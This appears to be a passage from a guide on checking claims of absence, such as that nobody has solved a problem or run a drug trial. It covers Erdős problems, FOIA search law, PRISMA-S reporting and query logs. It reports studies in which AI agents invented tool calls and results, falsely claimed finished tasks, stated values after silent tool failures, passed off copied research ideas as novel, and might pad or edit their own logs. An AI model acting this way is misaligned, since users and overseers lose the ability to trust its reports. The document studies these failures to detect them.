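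| What the agent produced | Problems |
|---|---|
| A reference to a published solution | 5 |
| Its own solution, but people later found an earlier one | 3 |
| The first known solution | 2 |
| The first known solution to one part of a problem | 3 |

So the literature already contained solutions to eight of the 13. The team first counted nine new solutions, then reduced the number to five as they checked the literature and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature harder than checking the mathematics. A proof-checking program could not have done the search for them, since it can confirm that a proof is correct but not that nobody has published one before.

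The earlier solutions were hard to find because nothing in them pointed to Erdős. A 1981 paper settled problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors apparently did not know they were answering one of his questions. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A search for "Erdős" and the problem's usual name is unlikely to find any of these.

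The share of eight in 13 doesn't apply to open problems in general, because the agent was most likely to answer the easy problems, and those were also the most likely to have a forgotten solution. The eight are only 1.1% of all 700 problems, but this is a minimum, because the agent may have missed other published solutions. Scientific American reported that by early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly through literature searches.

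Even the remaining five may not be new. Feng and colleagues call their classification "an upper bound on novelty". They find it highly plausible that mathematicians had already discovered these solutions but had not thought them worth publishing. If so, even a perfect search of the published literature would not find them.

Bloom has since chosen open problems differently for a test of AI systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how he selected 68 of the 652 problems that his site listed as open in August 2026. He looked for problems interesting and difficult enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Mathematicians had given most of them a great deal of attention over the past few decades.

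That attention is better evidence than the label. If somebody had solved one of these problems, specialists would probably have heard about it and cited the result, whereas a solution to problem 1089 could go unnoticed for more than forty years. The case that the problems are open still depends on Bloom's knowledge and on the date. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave AI agents an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier and $300 to spend on each problem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the problems and the other four solved none. This adds only a little support, because the agents had to write a complete computer-checked proof and could have failed even with a published solution in the collection.

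Experts can overlook even their own work. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a test based on results they had proved but not yet published. They first tried the questions on language models to make sure that no answers were in the training data. Soon after the launch, somebody found a partial proof of the problem contributed by Fields Medalist Martin Hairer on an archived copy of his own website.

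Lawyers had trouble with wording in searches long before AI chatbots. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search system that held about 40,000 documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed that their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20%. One reason was that people writing about an accident sometimes called it an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty". These lawyers were looking for evidence, but anyone who claims that no court has ruled on a point faces the same problem, because judges can describe one rule in many ways.

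A reader can judge from the topic how likely the search is to have missed an existing result. The risk is high if the result would be a small step for a specialist, if several fields use different names for the same idea, or if nobody would have a reason to publish it separately. In those cases, it is better to search for a description of the result than for its name, and to ask somebody in the field whether they have seen it.

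### Nobody had looked hard for earlier work

A research proposal that introduces "a new method" implies that nobody has published the method before. AI systems now write many such proposals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to examine 50 AI-written research documents and actively look for copying. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

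Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to verify every score of 4 or 5. The authors who replied confirmed substantial copying or borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including another six documents that had high scores but whose source authors were unreachable raises the share to 36%. The true figure could be higher, since the experts had limited time. But the experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them stricter, and confirmation from authors who stood to gain credit is only a partial safeguard.

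The instruction to look for copying seems to have mattered a lot. In an earlier study, experts who had no reason to suspect copying rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human-written ones. That study published four of the AI proposals as examples. Gupta and Pruthi included all four among their 50 documents, and two received confirmed scores of 4 or 5.

Most of the documents came from a system with its own novelty check. For each proposal, a language model wrote up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and collected up to 100 papers. It then picked the ten most similar and compared each with the proposal. The check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and documents that later scored 5 had passed it. So passing a novelty check means little unless someone has measured how often the check catches a copied idea.

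Better searching would solve only part of the problem. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a proposal after giving them an earlier paper that already contained the idea. If the paper describes a system that looks things up only when it is unsure of an answer, for example, a model proposing such a system should credit the paper and say what its own study would add. For comparison, they also had the models write proposals when given a paper on the same topic that didn't contain the idea.

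Across three experiments, having the right paper did not clearly reduce unsupported claims of novelty. Human annotators then examined 175 proposals written with that paper. Of these, 137 described the paper as relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the idea. Some proposals also claimed a different new contribution. Of 71 such claims, 37 were for something the paper already covered, 24 held up against it, and the annotators couldn't settle the other ten. The 24 may still not be new, because the annotators compared them with only one paper.

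Du and colleagues got better results by having the model check each claim before revising. The model finds the sentences that claim a contribution, links them to passages in the earlier paper, and checks against that paper whatever the proposal still presents as new. It then edits the text in at most four places. Human annotators judged that this corrected 72.2% of 240 faulty proposals, compared with 39.1% when the model received the same paper and revised directly, and 11.7% when it revised without the paper.

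A reader can apply the same test to any claim of novelty by asking which earlier work is closest and exactly what differs. If the proposal names no close earlier work, the search may have missed it. If it cites a close paper but describes the difference only in general terms, the reader should open that paper, because the "new" part may be in it. Models also make the opposite mistake of describing an open question as if somebody had already studied it.

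### The absence was an unstated assumption

Sometimes a system acts on a claim of absence without stating it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to import dates from a spreadsheet, and the agent writes a new function to validate them. The agent has acted as though the repository didn't already have such a function, but it never says so in its reply, so there is no statement to check.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overlook or ignore existing code. The researchers created 75 programming tasks in real Python repositories. Each task had five turns, and the agent's code from earlier turns stayed in the repository. The instructions described what the new code should do but never named the repository's functions that could help, so the agent had to find them. The researchers tested four models, each with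 two sets of tools, for a total of 3,000 turns.

A function counted as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body during that turn. Agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions from the original repository in the first turn, but only 35.4% by the fifth. Over the same period, the share of tasks in which an agent had rewritten the logic of an existing function rose from 13.8% to 50.8%. The new code still passed its tests about as often as before, so the test results alone wouldn't have revealed these changes.

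The 50.8% figure includes duplicates of functions the agent had read as well as functions it never opened, so it doesn't measure how often a search failed. Agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written in earlier turns, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Showing them the full source of those functions barely helped.

Better search tools might help an agent that never found the existing function, but they won't help one that read it and wrote its own version anyway. The agent's record of opened files shows which happened. If the function's file isn't in the record, the reviewer should treat the new code as resting on an unchecked claim that no such function existed. If it is, the reviewer can ask why the agent didn't use the function. There may be a good reason, such as a different date format.

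A programmer can also make the assumption explicit by asking the agent, before it writes anything, to list the closest existing functions and say why each one won't do. An empty list is then a claim the programmer can check.

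## Stating what was searched

A reader can't tell whether a search used too few terms or stopped too soon unless the searcher provides a search statement, which describes what they searched, how, when and with what limits. Medical reviewers, government agencies, patent examiners and court clerks had to report empty searches long before AI systems did, and their rules show what such a statement needs to contain.

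### Sources, terms, limits, dates and counts

A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question, using a method that its authors set in advance. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA-S*, list 16 items that authors should report about their searches. They started with 405 candidate items from 61 sources and narrowed them down through surveys of specialists, a meeting and public comments. These are the items that matter most when a search finds nothing:

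| What to report | Why it matters for a claim of absence |
|---|---|
| Each database, and the platform used to search it | At least ten platforms offer MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, and the same words can find different papers on each |
| Registries, websites and conference proceedings searched, and people contacted | Many studies never reach a journal, especially those with negative results |
| The full search strategy for each source, copied exactly as run | A missing synonym or a typing error is visible only in the exact text |
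| Any limits, with reasons, or a statement that there were none | A limit can hide the one study that would refute the claim |
| The date of the last search | Databases add new papers all the time |
| Any review of the strategy by another searcher | A second person may notice missing terms |
| The number of records from each source | A reader can rerun the search and compare |

Copying the exact search strategy can reveal limits that a summary would leave out. One example in PRISMA-S is a search of Embase, another large biomedical database, for papers on social media and professional conduct. Its last line restricts the results to English and removes conference papers and abstracts. Someone who read only that Embase had been searched wouldn't know that the search could not have found an article in German.

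A search limit can also exclude papers that the searcher meant to include. A search limited to randomised trials finds only papers that an indexer has already labelled as randomised trials. Labelling can take six months or more, so the search misses some of the newest trials.

The record count separates two kinds of empty result. If a query returned 900 papers and the searcher rejected them all, the searcher may have misjudged some of them. If it returned none, the query may have been faulty. For a web search, the statement should also include how many results the searcher read, since reviewers often stop after the first 20 or 50.

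Few reviews report all this. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined a random sample of 100 reviews that MEDLINE indexed in November 2021. Of the 453 database searches in these reviews, only 22 (4.9%) met all six of the PRISMA-S items that the study checked. The reviews gave the full strategy for 29.4% of the searches, the exact date for 22.7%, and the limits for 22.1%.

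The researchers also tried to rerun the searches as of their original dates. They counted a search as reproduced if the number of results was within 10% of the original. They reproduced 47 searches (10.4%), and reproduced every search in only one review. Six reruns differed from the reported number by more than 1,000%. Complete reporting seems to have helped, because they reproduced 16 of the 22 searches that met all six items but only 31 of the other 431. Part of that difference arose because many of the 431 had no reported count to compare with.

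Almost all of these reviews came out in 2021, the same year as PRISMA-S, so many of the authors had probably finished searching before they could read it. The figures therefore show how people reported searches without the checklist. Still, specialists writing for journals omitted the exact date of more than three searches in four, so users of AI systems should expect to have to ask for it.

### Every likely place

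Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. If the agency replies that it has none and the requester sues, the agency has to show that its search was adequate. The requester can't look through the files, so the judge relies mainly on the agency's sworn description of the search.

The usual standard for that description comes from *Oglesby v. the United States Department of the Army*, a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In 1985 Carl Oglesby asked the State Department and five other agencies for records, and the State Department replied that it had found none. It said in an affidavit, a sworn written statement, that staff had searched the record system "most likely" to contain what he wanted.

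The court ruled that this wasn't enough. The most likely place may not be the only likely one, so the department at least had to explain that no other system was likely to hold the records. It also hadn't given its search terms or explained how staff had searched. According to the court, an agency's affidavit needs to contain:

- the search terms
- the type of search
- a statement that the agency searched all files likely to contain the records, if such records exist

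PRISMA-S also includes the first two, but not the third. Authors can follow PRISMA-S by listing the databases they searched, even if they didn't search an obvious one. Under *Oglesby*, the searcher has to account for all the likely places. An AI system that has searched only PubMed for a drug trial would therefore have to explain why it didn't search the trial registries.

When several people share a search, the statement has to cover what each person did. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Judge Tatel (2017) considered requests for records about FBI agents who had posed as journalists. The FBI answered one request by saying it had found nothing, then found some records after the requesters sued. In its declarations, the FBI gave the exact terms for a search of its central index, but said only that individual offices had "completed" their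 searches. The court found its account of the office searches inadequate. The same gap can occur when an AI agent divides a search among other agents and passes on their reports of finding nothing. Its statement should give the sources and terms each agent used.

The FBI's lawyer argued that earlier cases requiring search terms had involved specific names or code words, whereas this request was vague. Tatel replied that an agency can describe what it did however vague the request was. If the terms were hard to choose, the agency can explain why and how it handled the problem. The same approach would work for an AI system asked whether anyone has tried a "similar" experiment, since it can list the kinds of similarity it searched for.

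### Terms that fit the claim

In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit applied the *Oglesby* standard to the CIA. In 2003 a group called Accuracy in Media and two other requesters had asked for records about Americans captured or missing in the Vietnam War. A lower court later ordered the CIA to search its operational files for material including 1,400 reports of live sightings and records of imagery, reconnaissance and rescue operations. The CIA reported that it had found nothing. It said it had used terms "such as" these, in various combinations:

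- POWs
- prisoners of war
- MIA
- missing in action
- Vietnam
- task force
- House Special POW
- image

Judge Millett (2025), in *Accuracy in Media v. Central Intelligence Agency*, ruled that these search terms were inadequate. They included "Vietnam" but not "Laos", although Accuracy in Media said there had been sightings in both countries. They left out "sighting", "imagery", "reconnaissance" and "rescue", which all described what the CIA had been told to look for. They referred to the House of Representatives but not the Senate, where a committee's investigators had reportedly found sighting reports. At the hearing, the government's lawyer couldn't say whether the search covered both the singular and plural of each term.

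A list of keywords doesn't describe a search unless it shows how the searcher combined them. The CIA argued that more specific terms might have excluded relevant documents, which can happen if a document has to contain every term. A search for "Vietnam AND Laos" finds no more documents than "Vietnam", and usually finds fewer. But "Vietnam OR Laos" finds everything "Vietnam" does, plus documents that mention only Laos. Millett pointed out that the CIA hadn't explained why it couldn't run separate searches.

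The CIA also argued that its list was only a sample of the terms it had used. It had never disclosed the others, and the court refused to assume that they covered what the list missed. The CIA then had to search again or file a new affidavit with adequate terms.

Anyone can make the same comparison with an AI system's search by listing the main words in the claim and their obvious synonyms, looking for each one in the statement, and asking why any are missing. In its guide to the act, the Department of Justice similarly advises agencies to be ready to explain why they didn't use a reasonable term that the requester suggested.

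Patent examiners partly solve the problem of wording by searching classification codes, which patent offices assign to inventions according to their technology. An examiner who reads everything under a code can find an earlier invention whatever its inventor called it, as long as somebody classified it correctly. Examiners therefore record codes as well as words. In the United States, their notes in the application file list the classes, databases and queries they searched, with dates. The European Patent Office's search report gives the technical fields searched and the date the search ended, and a separate sheet on search strategy lists the databases, classification codes and keywords.

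The date of a patent search matters because offices normally keep a new application secret for 18 months. Examiners can't find an application until it is published, so European examiners search again later for any that were still secret the first time.

### A reasonable search can miss the record

When a court approves an agency's search, it decides only that the search was reasonable. The Department of Justice explains that courts don't ask whether other relevant documents might exist, and that an adequate search doesn't have to be perfect.

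An agency can therefore win even when there are signs that it missed something. The guide cites a 2017 case in which people said they had sent complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission that weren't among the records it released. The judge held that these accounts alone didn't cast doubt on the search. If the commission had claimed that no other complaints existed, the same evidence would have counted heavily against it. Some courts have accepted that an agency needn't search at all if a search would be futile or too burdensome.

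An agency can also lose when the records requested may not exist. The D.C. Circuit decided only that the search terms the CIA had disclosed were a poor way to look for sighting reports, not that the CIA's files contained any.

A ruling that a search was reasonable doesn't establish that the record doesn't exist. The ruling takes the burden of searching into account, and a search can be reasonable given that burden while having a substantial chance of missing a record. But the legal test is useful because a judge can apply it without knowing whether the record exists. Similarly, a reader of an AI system's claim that there is no trial of a drug doesn't know whether one exists, but can see that the search left out the drug's other name.

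### When a missing record shows that nothing happened

In US federal courts, Rule 803(10) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as given in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search failed to disclose" a public record. A party can offer either one to prove that the record doesn't exist. They can also offer it to prove that an event didn't happen, but only if a public office regularly kept records of such events.

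*Another Can of Crawford Worms* (2010) gives the example of someone accused of driving without a licence. A clerk at the state licensing office searches for the defendant's record, finds none, and certifies this. The office keeps a record of everyone who has a licence, so the search satisfies the scope-containment rule, and the missing record indicates that the defendant didn't have one. The certificate couldn't show that the defendant had never driven a car, because no office keeps a list of everyone who has.

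The rule for written statements in civil cases is narrower. Under Rule 44(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which USLegal reproduces, a statement that a diligent search of "designated records" found no entry is evidence that those records contain no such entry. The word "designated" limits the statement to records that somebody has specified.

These rules allow a court to consider the certificate but don't make it conclusive. The clerk may have misspelled the defendant's name or missed a licence issued under a previous name. In a criminal case, a prosecutor who wants to use a certificate normally has to give written notice at least 14 days before the trial, and the defendant has seven days to object. If the defendant objects in time, the prosecutor can't rely on the certificate and needs a witness whom the defendant can question. vLex's *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records* traces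 this part of the rule to a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*.

The defence can ask which spellings the clerk searched for and which years the database covers. Calling a search "diligent" in a certificate, or "thorough" in an AI system's answer, doesn't provide either detail.

### Absent from a named collection

AI researchers also have to show that things don't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether language models would admit that they didn't recognise made-up terms. They created more than 60,000 terms by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry". To confirm that each term was new, they searched for it in Dolma v1.7, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books and computer code containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They searched for the exact phrase in four capitalisation patterns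 and discarded any term that appeared. They then counted any answer that gave information about a remaining term as a hallucination.

Jung and Gonen report the collection they searched, its version and the matching rule, so another researcher could repeat the search. They also warn that Dolma v1.7 stops in 2023 and that some of their "non-existent" terms may refer to real things missing from it. A reader can therefore tell that "non-existent" means "has no exact match in Dolma v1.7".

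Under this definition, "levamisole dermatitis" counts as non-existent because it had no match. But levamisole is a real drug, and doctors have described skin reactions to it under other names. A model that explained the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be making a sensible guess about something real, but the benchmark would count it as a hallucination. Most of the paper's examples look clearly invented, so such cases may be rare. Readers can spot this one only because the paper gives both the term and the rule for matching it.

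### A search statement for drug D

The example below is for the claim that no trial has tested drug D for condition C. The drug, its code number, the condition and all the figures are invented.

**Claim.** No trial, published or unpublished, has given drug D to people with condition C in order to treat C.

**What counts.** Any study that assigned people to a treatment, in any phase, country or year. Case reports and animal studies don't count.

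**Sources and results.** We ran every search on December 1, 2026.

| Source | Platform | Records |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Its own website | 14 |
| ICTRP, the World Health Organization's collection of trial registries | Its own website | 19 |
| MEDLINE and other PubMed records | PubMed | 46 |
| Embase | Embase.com | 83 |
| Total | | 162 |

**Search strategies.** For both registries, we searched for the drug alone:

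```
"drug D" OR "DX-417" OR "DX417"
```

For PubMed, we searched titles and abstracts for the drug and the condition:

```
("drug D"[tiab] OR "DX-417"[tiab] OR "DX417"[tiab])
AND
("condition C"[tiab] OR "C syndrome"[tiab] OR "C disease"[tiab])
```

For Embase, we used the same terms in its own format:

```
('drug D':ti,ab OR 'DX-417':ti,ab OR 'DX417':ti,ab)
AND
('condition C':ti,ab OR 'C syndrome':ti,ab OR 'C disease':ti,ab)
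```

**Limits.** We set no limits on language, date or type of study.

Before we ran the searches, a librarian who wasn't involved in the project reviewed the search strategies and added "C syndrome", an older name for the condition.

We removed 51 duplicates, which left 111 records. We rejected 104 of these based on their titles and summaries. We read six of the remaining seven in full, and none reported a trial that counts. We couldn't get the seventh, a 1994 conference paper in Japanese whose title mentions both D and C.

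**People contacted.** We wrote to the company that makes D on November 16, 2026, and had received no reply by December 1.

**Likely sources not searched.** Chinese-language journal databases, university theses, and the company's unpublished reports.

The searchers left condition C out of the registry searches so that they wouldn't miss a trial that used an unexpected name for it. Drug D has so few registered trials that they could read every record. This wouldn't be practical for a drug such as aspirin, which has thousands.

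The Japanese paper is the most important detail in the statement because it could refute the claim by itself. Someone with access to the right library could find out in an afternoon whether it does. If the searchers had left it out, their result would have looked more certain, and nobody would have known to check the paper.

The need to list the sources not searched follows from the *Oglesby* standard, because a reader can't judge whether a search covered the likely places without knowing which ones it missed. An AI system answering a quick question can give the sources, terms, limits and date in two or three sentences and provide the rest on request.

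### What the statement can't show

A search statement can be complete even if the search terms were poor. Rethlefsen and colleagues warn that PRISMA-S isn't a tool for judging the quality of a search, and it doesn't require authors to explain their choice of terms. Authors could follow every item and still search for only one of a drug's three names.

Reviewers could test their search terms by measuring what share of the relevant studies the terms find, but *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz and Nakagawa, 2025) notes that they rarely do this or report it. *Searching for studies*, a guide for authors of Campbell systematic reviews, which cover social policy, cites several studies that found errors in published search strategies. It recommends having a second specialist review the strategy, as the librarian did for drug D. That helps only if that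 specialist knows the missing term. The omission of "Laos" was easy to spot because the requester had mentioned it, but everyone could miss an old code number that only the company's former staff remember.

The statement also shows nothing about what is in sources that nobody searched, such as the Chinese-language journals in the drug D example.

A statement of what was searched doesn't prove that anyone ran the search as described. US agency officials make declarations about their searches under penalty of perjury, and courts presume that they are acting in good faith. A language model faces no such penalty, and it can write a plausible search strategy, with dates and record counts, without running a query. To rule this out, a reader needs a record made by the search software itself.

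## Keeping and checking the query log

A query log lists every search in order, with its results. A search statement that follows PRISMA-S gives the final strategy for each database. The log also includes the queries the searcher tried and abandoned, and the papers they opened and rejected.

### What each entry contains

A useful log gives:

- the query exactly as the search engine received it
- the source
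- the date and time
- whether the query ran successfully
- the number of results, and which ones the searcher saw
- the items opened, and how much of each
- the reason for rejecting each opened item

The query the search engine receives can differ from the one the model wrote. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) deliberately changed one value in an agent's request before the request ran, for example from London to Manchester. His logs kept both versions, so he could trace the resulting errors to the change.

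The log should record whether each query worked separately from what it returned, because a failed search can look like one that found nothing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up facts such as account balances with tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model always admitted the failure. When the tool reported "ok" but left the value blank, 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest, mostly because it stated a value anyway. Making the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer cut the rate of dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.87%. An agent that reads a failed search as "none" makes the same kind of mistake.

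An agent may also have seen only part of a document it "opened". In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on a fixed collection of 553 million documents. The agents' reading tool returned the first 200 lines of a document, and the agents could not request the rest.

Software can record everything on the list except the last item, the reason for rejecting a paper. The model writes that reason itself, so a reader can check it only by opening the paper.

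### Why the software has to write the log

Search software adds a log entry when it sends a query, so the entry is evidence that the query ran. A model can write the same entry even when no query ran.

*AgentAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps engineers tune a metal 3D printer. When the researchers took away its tools, it wrote fake tool calls in 80.4% of runs. In 17.5% of runs it also made up the result, in one case with a 90% confidence interval. Its instructions required it to use tools for every quantitative answer, which probably encouraged this. With neutral instructions it wrote no fake calls, but it still answered 90% of the relevant requests with predictions or recommendations that it had no tool to produce.

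Agents with working tools do this too. Gurram studied 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which an agent reported results without running any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. The main cause was the software around the model. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call, so the model's text contained a sensible request that had never reached the tool.

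People find it hard to spot an invented tool result from the answer alone. Gurram compared three human annotators with a program that checked each run's log. The annotators and the program disagreed about 18 of 85 runs. In eight of those, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and most of the annotators had accepted it. The annotators could compare the result only with a description of the task, whereas the program had the log and the correct tool results.

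*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found similar false reports, in which agents said they had finished a task although the record contained no such action. It recommends judging a run by what the agent sent.

The software should also keep the log where the model can't edit it, because an agent with access to its own log file could add entries. A digital signature on each entry would let a reader detect added entries, provided the agent can't use the signing key.

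### Checking a log in limited time

A reader with 15 minutes can do five things:

1. Compare the queries with the claim to find missing synonyms, as with a search statement.
2. Look for missing sources, languages and date ranges.
3. Rerun two or three queries and compare the number of results.
4. Open a few rejected items, starting with those whose titles come closest to the claim.
5. Run one query that the agent didn't try, aimed at the largest gap.

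The log below is invented, like the rest of the drug D example. It lists the queries an AI agent ran on December 2, 2026. The agent read every title they returned and answered that no trial has tested drug D for condition C.

| | Time | Source | Query | Status | Results | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | ClinicalTrials.gov | `"drug D"` | OK | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 10:04 | ICTRP | `"drug D"` | OK | 17 | 0 |
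| 3 | 10:07 | PubMed | `"drug D" AND "condition C"` | OK | 31 | 2 |
| 4 | 10:11 | PubMed | `"drug D" AND ("C syndrome" OR "C disease")` | OK | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 10:14 | Embase | `"drug D" AND ("condition C" OR "C syndrome" OR "C disease")` | OK | 80 | 1 |

The agent opened four items in full and gave these reasons for rejecting them:

- Registry record from query 1: the trial was for a different condition.
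- First paper from query 3: a report on a single patient.
- Second paper from query 3: a study in mice.
- Paper from query 5: a review with no new trial.

The queries use three names for the condition but only one for the drug, so they would miss any paper that calls the drug DX-417, the company's code number. A reader who didn't know the code could look for it in a chemical database such as PubChem, which lists a substance's other names. The rest of the search looks sound, since it covers two registries and two literature databases with no limits on language or date.

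The reader reruns query 3 and gets 31 results again, then opens the report on a single patient and agrees that it isn't a trial. For the extra query, they search Embase for the code number:

```
("DX-417" OR "DX417") AND ("condition C" OR "C syndrome" OR "C disease")
```

This returns nine records, six of which the agent had already seen. One of the other three is the 1994 Japanese conference paper that the searchers in the earlier example couldn't obtain. It may report a trial of D for C, so the agent's answer should have been "unknown".

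### How often agents fail to look

Liang, Liu and colleagues (*SearchAuditor*, 2026) ran eight search agents on hard questions from five benchmarks to find out why such agents fail. They collected 1,243 runs that ended in a wrong answer and whose records showed what had gone wrong. Four of the researchers went through the records, with suggestions from a language model, and marked the earliest decision that led to each failure.

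In about 23% of the failed runs, the main cause was that the agent never searched for or inspected the evidence it needed, which the researchers call a search coverage gap. This gap caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% among those that searched most. The agents that searched most failed more often in other ways, such as settling on an answer that broke one of the question's conditions.

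In a quarter of the failed runs, the agent had retrieved material that contained the correct answer word for word. A reader therefore has good reason to open some of the rejected items as well as look for missing queries.

The percentages may not apply to claims of absence, because the researchers excluded runs in which every search returned nothing, and those runs are the most likely to end in "there is none".

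The study also tested ways to recover from a failed search. The researchers restarted 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on a different benchmark. Returning to the faulty step and telling the agent what to do differently fixed 17.4% of them. Starting over fixed 9.4%, and returning to the faulty step with the message "Reconsider your approach carefully before continuing" fixed 5.6%. So a reader who finds a gap in a log should name the missing query rather than ask the agent to look harder.

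### When one lookup would have settled it

Agents sometimes skip a single available check that would settle the question. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables describing five candidates and asked which candidate, if any, was the only one that qualified. One entry that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. Bronder told the models that this meant "unknown", not "false", and explained how to look up the entry.

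Qwen3-32B named a candidate without looking in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). Gemma 4 used the lookup every time.

Bronder then went back to the point where Qwen made each of its 33 claims and continued the conversation with three different lookup results. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the lookup showed they were wrong and kept all 33 when the lookup supported them. When the lookup returned no information, the extra turn never changed Qwen's answer, which is another reason to run the missing query instead of asking the agent whether it is sure.

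In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a program looked for these unsupported claims automatically. It tried each possible value of the missing entry and ordered the lookup if the right answer depended on the value. It ordered 21 lookups, which corrected the ten answers that had been wrong. The other 11 had been right by luck, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown that they were unsupported.

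The tasks were artificial, and the program could identify exactly which entry was missing. Nobody can list in advance every query that might turn up a trial of drug D. But a reader can run a smaller version of the program's check by asking which source, if missed, could most easily change the answer, and then seeing whether the log includes it.

### Accepting a recorded search

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had to decide when a search was good enough to rely on. Some of the questions in CMASS ask for a complete set of items or for a count, so the answer implies that no other item qualifies. In the version of October 2026, the researchers accept such an answer on any of three grounds:

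- A document gives the full list or its size.
- The question covers a fixed group, and they have checked every member.
- A recorded search has found no further member and left no plausible candidate unresolved.

For the third, an AI auditor searches for lists, known candidates by name, and descriptions of the category, and inspects the top 50 results of each query. A second agent, the hunter, then tries to find items the auditor missed. A third agent checks the hunter's evidence, and one of the researchers reviews the findings. The software saves the queries, documents and quotations.

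Failing to find evidence about a candidate doesn't count for or against it. If the auditor can't establish whether a plausible candidate belongs in the set, the answer can't pass until someone settles that or changes the question.

One question was how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The original answer was two, based on data that listed only sisters. The audit found a document that mentioned a brother who had lived for two days. The researchers changed "siblings" to "sisters", which made the answer correct.

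They say a recorded search doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because proving it would require checking all 553 million documents, which they consider infeasible. Their procedure is still much stronger than one agent's "I found nothing", because the hunter's job is to prove the first search wrong.

### Changing results, long logs, padding and privacy

A reader who reruns a query on the live web may get different results because pages and rankings have changed. The log should therefore include the results the agent saw, so that a reader can judge the original search. A rerun is still worthwhile because it can find newly published material.

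When the source stays fixed, rerunning a query can reproduce its stored result exactly. Gurram's simulated tools reproduced all 10,396 stored results he tested. Rerunning the queries is better than rerunning the agent, because an agent may choose different queries the second time. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues warn that different queries can change the evidence even when the collection stays the same.

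Length is a more serious problem. The failed runs in SearchAuditor averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, and Liang and colleagues call reading them from start to finish without guidance "prohibitively slow". But three quarters of that text was tool output. The runs averaged 57 searches and page visits, so a log with one line for each would fit on two or three pages. A reader can read those lines and open the full text only where something looks wrong.

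AI can help with the reading but can't yet replace it. The best automatic auditor in the study used GPT-5.5 to review each run from three angles and then decide between the reviews. It found the faulty step, identified the cause and proposed an acceptable repair in 32.3% of runs. It also started with the information that every run had failed, which a reader of a new claim doesn't have.

A long log can also give a false impression of thoroughness. A system that learns to please human raters could pad its log with easy queries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists training methods that reward retries or extra searches. Encouraging persistence makes sense, since a sensible query can fail because a document uses another name. But Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, warn that rewarding every search could lead to redundant ones. Their bonus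 applies only if the answer earns some credit. Each search or other tool call adds 0.5% to the answer's score, up to a maximum of 30 calls.

*SAAS* (2026) takes the opposite approach and penalises extra searches. For questions that need a search, it deducts points from a correct run for each search beyond the fewest used by any correct run. This could backfire for claims of absence. If the true answer is "none", a run that searches once and gives up is correct, so the method would penalise every correct run that searched more carefully.

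Readers can judge a query log by what each query could have found rather than by the number of queries. Ten versions of `"drug D" AND "condition C"` with the words reordered are little more useful than one. In the invented log, one query for DX-417 was more useful than another 20 for "drug D".

Logs can also expose private information. A query might name a patient, reveal a company's plans or describe a scientist's unpublished idea. Bronder's records may contain file paths and other details of the computers he used. He says a public release would need a redacted copy, with a list linking each file to a hash of the private original. An inspector with access to the original could then check it against the listed hash and compare it with the redacted copy.

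Redaction makes some of the checks impossible, because a reader can't look for missing synonyms if the search terms are blacked out. In that case, someone allowed to see the full log, such as a hospital's librarian, could check it and report what they looked for.

### What research tools show their users

Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, tested AI tools that search the literature and found that users got limited information about which sources and databases the tools had chosen. The results were also hard to reproduce and the sources varied in quality, so Dathe and colleagues concluded that the tools were unsuitable for systematic reviews. Earlier studies they cite found it unclear how such tools selected and ranked papers.

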